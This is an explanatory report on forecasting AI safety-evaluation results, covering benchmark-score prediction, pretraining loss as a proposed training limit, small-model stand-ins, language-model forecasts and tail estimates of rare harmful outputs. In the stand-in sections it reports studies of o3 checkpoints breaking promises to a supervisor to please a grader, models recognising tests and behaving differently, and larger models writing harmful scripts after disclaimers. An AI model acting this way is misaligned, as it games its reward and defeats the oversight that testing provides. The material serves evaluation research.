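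Of all the benchmarks, the safety suite also has the weakest correlation with its closest match. That match is HumanEval, a coding test and so a surprising match for a test of refusals. The correlation is 0.62, which means HumanEval scores account for about 39% of the variation in safety scores. The median benchmark has a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match, although some of those correlations rest on as few as five models.

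One suite can't show how predictable safety tests are in general, but propensity is probably harder to predict than capability. A developer can train a model to refuse more requests without changing its coding score, whereas a model that gets better at writing and debugging software will probably get better at hacking too. I expect known scores to help predict results on a cyber range, but to be of little use for predicting deception.

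The developer with the cyber range could add its own test to the table as a new column, since BenchPress accepts private scores. In an experiment on 23 well-covered benchmarks, the 80% prediction interval for another model was typically 32 points wide with scores from only five models on a benchmark, and 23 points wide with scores from twenty, the number the developer has. At that width, a prediction of 38% would come with a range of about 26.5% to 49.5%, just short of the 50% danger threshold. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the true score has about a 10% chance of being above that range. Skipping the test is then worthwhile only if missing a dangerous score would cost less than about ten times as much as the test. These estimates assume that the cyber range behaves like an ordinary benchmark and that the new model resembles the old ones.

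### What a median error hides

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report median errors because a few very large misses would dominate an average. But those large misses are the ones that lead to false rule-outs, and the median would not change if the worst tenth of the predictions were wrong by 60 points instead of 20.

The interval widths give some idea of the large misses. If errors followed a normal distribution with a median size of 4.6 points, a 95% interval would be about 27 points wide, but BenchPress needed about 35. The error also varied roughly fortyfold from the easiest model to the hardest, so predictions for a particular model can be very poor even when the overall median is good.

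The reliability estimate catches some of these cases but can miss others, because it relies on the scores already in the table and on disagreement among predictors that all use those scores. Suppose a new model has ordinary scores on its five known benchmarks but is the first that can sustain a long attack without losing track of it. The predictors would give similar results, the table would contain many models with similar scores, and the estimate would rate a badly wrong prediction as reliable. Before relying on a median, an evaluator should check the largest underestimates among past predictions and which models they involved.

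### Observational scaling laws

Much of this work builds on observational scaling laws, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced in 2024. An ordinary scaling law relates performance to training compute, and researchers usually fit one by training a series of increasingly large models. Ruan and colleagues instead used the published scores of existing models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the method as condensing scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks into a few capability measures, then fitting a separate curve for each harder task to predict performance from those measures.

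Other researchers had already found that a few factors explain most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation across 591 models. Ruan and colleagues used such factors to predict models' performance, including that of stronger models from weaker ones.

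Later methods relaxed the need for a fixed set of inputs or added structure. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues applied collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products, to language-model scores. Sloth, from 2025, models underlying skills to predict scores on several benchmarks across model families. BenchPress accepts any combination of known scores.

BenchPress predicted scores on the sparse public table more accurately than an older method, observational scaling laws. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave the older method the eight most complete benchmarks as inputs and got a median error of 5.94 points, against 4.63 for BenchPress. When they filled in the whole table first, the older method's error rose to 12.17. But this was a difficult setting for the older method, which is meant for nearly complete data, with under 5% of scores missing.

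The researchers also say that observational scaling laws are better suited to predicting the scores of a stronger model when the table contains no model of comparable strength. This is the usual situation in frontier safety testing, so the lower error on the public table does not settle which of the two methods a developer should use for a new flagship model.

### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

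A developer can measure one indicator of capability, the model's loss, before anyone runs a test. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its *loss* is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and *perplexity* is the exponential of the loss. Measuring loss takes one pass over text the model has not seen, with no harness, tools or grader.

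In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

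In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. The proposal is for developers to agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage, which bases the limits on "perplexity and other measurements".

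Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan agreed that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it: loss misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and capping it would push companies toward reinforcement learning.

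Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. It can add a great deal of capability without changing the loss from pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures that Kaplan gave, with capability measured on Anthropic's own index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
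| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A developer that predicted cyber-range scores from loss alone would have forecast the same score for GPT-4o and o1, and a higher score for GPT-4.5 than for o3. Loss also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

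Loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but two broad capability indices show no matching break in their trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Whatever the cause, a curve fitted to loss and capability data from before 2026 would probably have predicted a larger jump in capability than the indices show.

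The objection about gaming is clearest with tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose one company's tokenizer splits a text into 1,000 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. Another company's tokenizer splits the same text into 1,300 smaller tokens. If its model predicts the whole text equally well, the total is still 900, but the average is 0.69, inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. A company could make its model look further from the limit by switching to larger tokens.

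Measuring loss per character would remove that problem, but each company also uses its own private code as the test text. According to oaoage's account of Anthropic's position, only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Losses could be compared directly if every company used the same text and nobody trained on it.

Under a cap, companies could still improve everything except pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress that would allow, using reasoning models whose weights are public. At a fixed perplexity, their score on a general capability index still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap had made reinforcement learning one of the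 few ways left to improve. Kaplan warns that this shift "may be a more dangerous path," in a post quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Pachocki's original wording partly addresses this, because a limit that also used other measurements could register gains from reinforcement learning, but it doesn't specify which ones. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who supports perplexity as a natural metric to track and set limits around. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is useful even if the numbers are not comparable between companies at first, because the trend across each company's own models is informative. Kaplan would combine several measures, which oaoage lists as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

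For the developer with the cyber range, loss is most useful as a warning. If the new model's loss is well below that of all twenty source models, the prediction is an extrapolation and the developer should run the model on the range. A loss similar to the source models' is much weaker evidence that the prediction is reliable, since o1 and GPT-4o had the same loss but different capabilities.

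## Using smaller models and language-model forecasts as stand-ins

Before a model finishes training, its developer has no benchmark scores or final loss to use in planning safety tests. The developer can instead run a related model on the test, or ask a language model to forecast the result from a description.

### What a stand-in has to match

The related model might be a *smaller sibling*, which the developer trained in much the same way but with fewer parameters, or an *earlier checkpoint*, a version of the target saved partway through training. Once the target exists, the related model might also be a *distilled copy*, a model that takes less compute to run and was trained to imitate the target's outputs.

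How closely the stand-in has to resemble the target depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. Predicting an average score only requires a stable relationship between the two models' averages, which the evaluator can estimate from earlier pairs of models. Deciding which tasks deserve the most attempts requires the same tasks to be hard for both models. Predicting the result of each task requires the stand-in to succeed and fail on the same tasks as the target.

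Suppose a small sibling of the target model solves 20% of the tasks in a hacking test, and the target solves 60%, including everything the sibling solved. The sibling's results never rank a task the target fails above one the target solves. But copying those results would correctly predict the target's result on only 60% of the tasks, the 20% that both models solve and the 40% that both fail. Predicting that the target solves every task would be equally accurate. Even two models with the same average score can differ on every task, if each solves a different half.

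A sibling is therefore most useful for averages and rankings. *CELEUS* (2026) pairs small models with larger ones, such as Llama-3-8B with Llama-3-70B, to estimate results on questions the larger model has not answered. A distilled copy is more likely to match individual answers, at least on prompts like those the developer used to distill it. Those prompts may well include few attempts to hack a network, so the copy could match the target on ordinary work and still be much worse at hacking. An earlier checkpoint shares the target's architecture and most of its training data, but lacks what the target learns later in training.

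### Predicting capability from a smaller model

Small models make poor stand-ins on hard tasks because they fail nearly all of them. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) points out that if an ability appears only above a certain size, nobody can study it in smaller models. Small models have predicted pretraining loss well. In one case, researchers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models that used a thousandth of the computing power. Predictions of benchmark scores have had more mixed results.

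*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information out of a small model. The paper compares a 1-billion-parameter model with 13- and 32-billion-parameter models at points in training from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the larger models improved steadily with training, while the small model's accuracy was noisy and drifted downward.

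Their method, rBridge, does not require the small model to solve anything. A frontier model first writes out its reasoning for each problem. The evaluator then calculates how much probability the small model gives to each token of that reasoning, and scores the token as

−log(p) × w

Here p is the small model's probability for the token, and w is a weight based on the frontier model's confidence in it. The weight is meant to emphasise important steps over formatting. Suppose the small model gives a probability of 0.2 to both a key number and a line break, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The number adds 1.45 to the score and the line break adds 0.16. A lower total means the small model gives good reasoning a higher probability. A fitted curve then converts the total into the larger model's accuracy.

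Averaged over six benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and coding, the predictions for the 13-billion-parameter model were off by 1.4 points, compared with 3.7 for predictions from the small model's own accuracy. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the errors were 1.5 and 19.8 points. The written reasoning accounts for nearly all of the improvement, because without the weights the errors were still only about 1.5 points for both larger models.

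These errors are small enough to be useful, but Koh and colleagues fitted each curve to results from the larger model itself and tested it on other points in the same training run. Most of those points would have fallen between points used in the fit, so the test was mainly of interpolation. In a harder test, they fitted the curve on one training dataset and used it to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. Four of the five predictions were within 1.5 points of the true score. On the fifth benchmark, a test of common sense, the curve predicted 54.3% and the model scored 44.6%.

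König and colleagues describe the same weakness in scaling laws, which several teams have found to hold only while the training data mix stays the same. They add that experiments on small models can't show whether a prediction carries over to larger models, so somebody has to check it at the larger scale.

An evaluator could try rBridge on a hacking test by using the transcript of a successful attack as the reasoning. Before GPT-6 Astra, though, no AI transcript of a successful attack on Zero Energy existed, so a human expert would have had to write one. Koh and colleagues also tested rBridge on short problems rather than attacks lasting hours. It still worked after they gave the 13-billion-parameter model supervised fine-tuning, but they did not test it on models after reinforcement learning.

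Smaller models in the same family have also been used to predict results closer to safety work. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, for example to detect a harmful request. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits curves to the probe errors of at least three small models in a family and uses them to predict the error for the next size up. The prediction was within 0.02 of the true error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit came within 0.02 in only 54% of cases. The curves do extrapolate beyond the fitted models, but by only one size, and they predict how well a monitoring tool will work rather than what the model will do.

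### Predicting propensity from a sibling or a checkpoint

A larger model usually beats its smaller siblings on tests of capability, so an evaluator at least knows which way the stand-in is likely to be wrong. There is no such rule for propensity. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of safety, security and privacy, gives these rates of unsafe responses for Google's Gemma 3 models:

| Parameters | Unsafe responses |
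|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.2% |
| 4 billion | 8.6% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% |
| 27 billion | 14.5% |

The smallest model's rate would have understated the largest one's by more than half. Extrapolating a trend is also inaccurate. When rates are plotted against the logarithm of size, a straight line through the two smallest models predicts 10.5% for the 12-billion model, which is 5 points too low. A line through the 4-billion and 12-billion models predicts 20.8% for the largest, which is 6 points too high.

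The larger models often opened with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful answer in full. In one example, the 1-billion-parameter model refused to explain how to manipulate a colleague, while the 27-billion-parameter model warned against it and then wrote a script. A grader that checked only for cautious language might miss that difference.

An earlier checkpoint is closer to the target than any sibling, but propensity can change a lot within a single training run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They examined how far each checkpoint did what it believed its grader rewarded, even when its users or developers wanted something else.

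They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

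| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 points to 78. An evaluator who used the early checkpoint as a stand-in for the late one would have made an estimate 47 points too low in one condition and 15 points too high in the other, so no single correction would have fixed both.

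The researchers saw a similar trend in a much more harmless setting, where the documents described preferences about coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader more, while how they resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed much less. The trend was weak or mixed in two of the four evaluations the researchers examined most closely. To check the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please one authority, and it identified the right authority in most tests.

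The percentages would not apply to a released model, because these checkpoints had no safety training and the researchers had deliberately changed their beliefs. But they show that two checkpoints from one run can respond very differently to the same situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, recommends auditing checkpoints during training. An evaluator can then also see whether a propensity has settled. If its rate is still changing between checkpoints, the latest checkpoint is a poor stand-in for the finished model.

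### When only the target recognises the test

A model that realises it is in a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Let r be the share of test cases that a model recognises, a its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and b its rate in the others. Its result on the test is then

ra + (1 − r)b

Suppose a small sibling model never recognises the test and deceives its user in 10% of cases. The target recognises 80% of the test cases as tests and deceives in 1% of them. It mistakes the other 20% for real use and deceives in 10% of those. Its test result would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, so the sibling's 10% predicts that result poorly. The 10% figure is a better prediction of the target's behaviour in real use, provided the target recognises real use as real. Adjusting the predictor to match the test result would make it worse at predicting deception in real use.

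A test can also overstate how often a model would break promises in use, because the model may break more of them when it thinks a grader rewards finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues found that some models treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a trap. In one case, GPT-5.5 chose the users' preferred coding style because it thought it was being tested. This is one reason they changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

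If test recognition rose steadily with model size, evaluators could allow for it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a pattern in 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters, using probes for an internal distinction between tests and real use. The study excluded the Qwen family, which did not follow the trend, on the grounds that its training data may have contained benchmark material.

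*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and found no steady rise with size. The probe signal went up and down as models got larger in Qwen 2.5 and fell in Gemma 2. When asked directly whether a prompt came from a test, the smallest Gemma 2 model was right 77% of the time and the largest 51%, about the same as guessing. Manek also checked for signs that the models had memorised the benchmark and found none. The evaluator therefore has to check recognition separately in the stand-in and the target, and checking the target requires some real runs.

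### Forecasting scores from a description

A language model can forecast a test result without anyone having to run a related model. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published benchmark results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each result, they described the task and how it was run, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. They then asked other language models to predict the score on a scale of 0 to 100.

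GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025. Predicting the average score every time would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0. In a small pilot study, seven doctoral students had an average error of 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 from predicting the average score.

The predictions were probably not just recalled from published results. Park and colleagues also had GPT-5 forecast 79 results as soon as the papers appeared, before search engines had indexed them. Its average error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 when it could search for related work. With search, it was more than 50% confident in 23 of its forecasts, and the average error on those was 9.3 points.

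GPT-5's forecasts were off by an average of 15.8 points on the 63 results from safety benchmarks. If we assume the errors are normally distributed and unbiased, their standard deviation is about 20 points. A forecast of 38% would then mean a 27% chance that the true score was above a 50% danger threshold. Skipping the test would be worthwhile only if the harm from missing a score above the threshold were less than about 3.7 times the expense of running the test.

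Forecasts are better at ranking results. When Park and colleagues compared parts of the same dataset under otherwise identical conditions, GPT-5 identified the harder part much more often than chance, especially when the true scores were far apart. On the safety benchmarks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.74. That may be good enough for choosing which tests to run first.

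The forecasting errors also suggest caution on tests with many steps. Among the 100 largest errors on tests scored by accuracy, Park and colleagues attributed 32 to underestimating how mistakes build up over several steps. If a single failure ends a 32-step network attack, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the whole attack 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack 72% of the time. A forecaster can't tell from a description of the range which per-step rate is closer to a new model's.

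Park and colleagues predicted scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and their best forecaster was newer than both. Their study mainly shows how well a language model can predict a familiar model's score on a new test, but forecasts for frontier safety tests would usually involve an unfamiliar model.

### The NeurIPS competition

The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition tests forecasts together with small numbers of real results. Stanford AIMS randomly assigned benchmarks to a public training pool or a hidden test pool. Each entry is a program that receives the text of a question and details of an AI system, such as its name, developer, release date and harness. It outputs the probability that the system answers the question correctly. The program may call approved language models but can't search the web.

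The organisers split the questions of each hidden benchmark into two halves. The program can reveal up to 31 of a system's graded answers from one half, and it has to predict the answers in the other half. Questions arrive one at a time, and the program either reveals the answer or loses the chance to see it. The score combines the Brier scores after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 revealed answers:

0.1B₀ + 0.2B₁ + 0.2B₃ + 0.2B₇ + 0.2B₁₅ + 0.1B₃₁

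Predictions made with three or fewer answers carry half the weight, so the contest strongly rewards a good starting estimate. A program with Brier scores of 0.22, 0.18, 0.145, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09 gets a final score of 0.14.

A safety evaluator would want a score that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, but the competition penalises both equally. It also requires at least 80 questions per benchmark, so AISI's 70-task hacking test would be too small to enter. Stanford AIMS has not yet published final results, but one team has described its entry and trial runs in detail.

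### What language models know about other AI systems

In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, a few public facts about it and up to eight sample questions from a benchmark, then asked what share of the benchmark the system would answer correctly. The prompt also included eight examples from other benchmarks with the true scores.

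The team measured the value of Claude's estimate by how many graded answers would be equally informative. If a system's true success rate is 50%, a simple estimate from four answers typically misses by about 17 points. Claude's typical error was also 17 points on 277 cases from competition benchmarks, so its estimate was as informative as four answers, with a 90% interval of zero to ten. On 400 cases from benchmarks the team had not used in development, its typical error was 13 points and its estimate was as informative as eight answers.

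Saving four to eight answers makes little difference on a quiz with thousands of questions, but those answers could be most of the test on a cyber range where one attempt takes 15 hours. Whether an evaluator can rely on that saving depends on where the forecaster's knowledge comes from, and Claude's came almost entirely from the system's name. With the same sample questions, Claude put 81.7% of pairs of systems in the right order when given only their names and 82.0% when given full descriptions. In a smaller sample, hiding the system's identity made Claude's estimate nearly as poor as guessing 50% every time.

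Other language models performed similarly. GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly ordered 77% to 80% of 4,181 pairs of systems, compared with 64% for assuming that the newer system is better. When each benchmark counted equally, the models were right 71% to 75% of the time, compared with 63% for that assumption.

All of those systems predated the forecasters' training cutoffs, which are when their training data end. The advantage over release dates shrank for newer systems, as this table shows. The row for GPT-4.1 uses different benchmarks from the other two.

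| Forecaster | Systems older than its cutoff | Systems newer than its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21 points better than release date | 4 points worse |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 points better | 8 points better |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 10 points better | 7 points better |

Part of the decline came from the newer systems being harder to order, not from missing knowledge, since a simple regression on release dates, developers and words in the names, such as "mini" or "pro", lost about as much accuracy. Claude's remaining advantage came from ranking OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems against other developers' systems. Among those two companies' systems alone, it did no better than the release date. Its advantage also nearly disappeared on benchmarks released after its cutoff, where it ordered only 2 percentage points more pairs correctly, with a 90% interval that included zero.

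This is a serious limitation for safety testing, because the model being tested is by definition newer than the forecaster's training data and may not have a public name. In a pilot on 13 cases with systems released from June 2026 on, Claude's typical error was 30 points, compared with 32 for always guessing 50%. Ranking the newer systems by their published scores on other benchmarks worked best, putting 83% of pairs in the right order. A developer that already has a few ordinary benchmark scores for its new model should probably use those, with a method like BenchPress, before relying on a language model's forecast.

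Shan and colleagues also report that Claude's estimates explained 50% to 89% of the true differences between systems on seven older benchmarks. These percentages don't reflect any error shared by all the systems on a benchmark. If every estimate were 20 points too low, the percentages would not change, but a comparison with a danger threshold could easily be wrong.

### Updating a forecast with real answers

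The team's program combines Claude's estimate with real answers as they arrive. It first moves the estimate q toward 50%, which guards against overconfidence:

m = 0.5 + 0.75(q − 0.5)

It then counts m as if it were four graded answers. After n real answers, k of them correct, the prediction is

(k + 4m) / (n + 4)

Suppose Claude estimates that a new model will solve 20% of the tasks in a hacking test. The starting prediction is then m = 0.5 + 0.75 × (−0.3) = 0.275, or 27.5%. The evaluator runs three tasks and the model solves two, so the prediction becomes (2 + 1.1) / 7, or 44%. If the model has solved 20 tasks after 31 attempts, the prediction is (20 + 1.1) / 35, or 60%, which is close to the observed rate of 65%. Claude's estimate was far too low, but it has little influence after 31 attempts.

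The rule would work badly for rare misbehaviour. Even if Claude estimated a rate of zero, the starting prediction would be 12.5%, and after 31 cases without misbehaviour it would still be 1.4%, about 40 times the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

In five trial runs of the competition, the language model's estimate lowered the Brier score before the first answer from 0.250 to 0.199, and it helped in 33 of 39 cases. In simulations, the benefit was mostly gone after about seven answers. The overall competition score doesn't show a clear gain. Three early runs without any help from a language model scored between 0.158 and 0.170, and the five runs with the estimate scored between 0.159 and 0.195, but each run used different systems, so these scores aren't directly comparable. On eight other benchmarks held out from development, the estimate helped on five and hurt on three, with no measurable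 difference on average.

### Predicting each task and declining when unsure

Claude estimated the performance of systems much better than the difficulty of questions. On four of five large benchmarks, its estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but only 7% to 42% of the differences in difficulty between questions. An evaluator who wants to skip particular tasks needs to know how difficult individual questions are.

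In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested predictions of this kind for 41 language models. They trained programs called assessors on each model's past results. An assessor estimates the chance that the model will answer a new question correctly, without running the model. If that chance is too low, the assessor can reject the question, and the evaluator can then run the real test or send the question to a person.

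The researchers measured how many questions an assessor could accept while the model's error rate on them stayed below a chosen limit. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and tested them on other MMLU-Pro questions and on BIG-Bench Hard, a different collection of tasks. The table shows the result for the best pair of model and assessor at each limit.

| Highest error rate allowed | Accepted on the familiar test | Accepted on the new test |
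|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 49% |
| 10% | 22% | 4% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% |

The 20% limit was fairly easy to meet because the best model already answered about 75% of the familiar questions correctly, so an assessor had to remove only a few of its failures. At stricter limits, the assessor had to recognise nearly all the failures, and the usable share fell sharply. The figures are also slightly inflated because they come from the best of 492 pairs.

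These figures cover only confident predictions of success. Dangerous-capability testing needs predictions of failure, because an evaluator who skips a task usually wants to record it as failed. Those predictions might be more or less accurate. If they were equally accurate, an evaluator who could accept one mistake in ten could skip about three tasks on a new 70-task hacking test.

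## Estimating the rate of rare misbehaviour

Some of the most important safety results are rates very close to zero. A model that sabotages its user's code once in a million conversations would do so about ten times a day if it held ten million conversations a day. An evaluator who read a few thousand of those conversations would probably find no sabotage.

### What a count of zero shows

If a model misbehaves at rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore produce at least one case more than 95% of the time, so if no cases appear, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply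 it to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

A thousand runs without misbehaviour show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is probably below one in a million takes three million such runs. These would cost $30,000 if each run were a short reply costing a cent, but about $500 million at $168 a run, the median cost of a solve by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range.

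Measuring a rate takes more runs than bounding it. With k observed cases, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so an evaluator needs ten cases to reduce it to 32%. If the misbehaviour occurs once in a million runs, observing ten cases takes about ten million runs.

The rule also assumes that the evaluator notices every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero means little until we know how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a grader catches only half of the cases, the bound doubles to 6/n. Three million runs on the same thousand prompts also reveal little about how a model behaves on other prompts. Using realistic conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, helps with this but still can't measure the rate of very rare events.

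Evaluators need fewer runs if they assume a form for the *tail*, the rare and extreme end of the distribution. The estimate then has sampling error, which shrinks as they add runs, and error from the discrepancy between the assumed and actual tail, which more runs of the same kind won't remove.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the probability that a model's output for that prompt shows the behaviour in question. It carries much more information than a single output, which either shows the behaviour or doesn't. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests. The model's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but sampling 10,000 replies per request produced at least one harmful reply for 74% of them.

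Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small evaluation to forecast the highest in a larger deployment. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. From an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, they can roughly estimate Q(100) and Q(1,000), and they aim to predict Q(100,000).

They first convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

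Extreme-value theory describes the largest of many independent draws. For a wide range of starting distributions, the suitably rescaled maximum approaches one of only three forms. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel form, in which the probability that the maximum is at most ψ is

F(ψ) = exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the location and β the spread. When ψ is large, the inner exponential is small. Since exp(−ε) is about 1 − ε for small ε, the probability of exceeding ψ is

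1 − F(ψ) ≈ exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)

The logarithm of this is a straight line in ψ. The maximum of m draws is about m times as likely as a single draw to exceed a high score, which only shifts the line up or down. The share S(ψ) of prompts that score above ψ therefore also follows a line in the tail:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a = −1/β

One prompt in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n. Substituting that and solving for the score gives

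ψ(n) = β(log n + b)

Converting back to probabilities gives a power law, with C a constant:

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−β)

The evaluator finds a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores. The theory doesn't guarantee a Gumbel tail, since it allows two other forms. Jones and colleagues justify assuming a Gumbel tail partly by analogy with the scaling laws for pretraining loss, and then check how well the assumption works.

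Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, the fitted line puts Q(100) at 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) at 10⁻⁶. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by 0.75, so the exponent would be −4.5 at 10,000 prompts and about −3.4 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then have an elicitation probability of about one in 2,400, although no prompt in the evaluation was much above one in a million.

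Extrapolating that far makes the forecast sensitive to small changes in the fit. If the line had put Q(1,000) at 10⁻⁵·⁵, about three times higher, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 0.0025, six times higher.

The largest elicitation probability is not the rate of misbehaviour, which is the average over all prompts. To forecast whether any case will occur, Jones and colleagues combine the measured probabilities with the extrapolated ones in what they call the aggregate risk:

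1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of seeing misbehaviour at least once can be high even if every prompt looks fairly safe. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing misbehaviour, the chance of at least one case is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about hazardous substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most experiments they calculated the probability of one fixed answer. This is fast because it requires no sampling, but it misses every other wording of the same information. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

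The table shows the average error for the worst prompt in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Prompts evaluated | Prompts in deployment | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 1.37 | 2.26 |

With 100 prompts, the Gumbel-tail method did no better than the baseline. With 1,000 it did clearly better, but a typical forecast was still off by a factor of about 20. Across all settings, its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

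The method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, so it is less likely to wrongly rule out a risk. When it used 1,000 prompts to forecast aggregate risk in deployments of up to 500,000, its forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

Errors were much smaller when the behaviour was more common. In a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling 100 or 500 replies to each prompt, and the average error for the worst prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. A behaviour has to be fairly common to appear in so few samples, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

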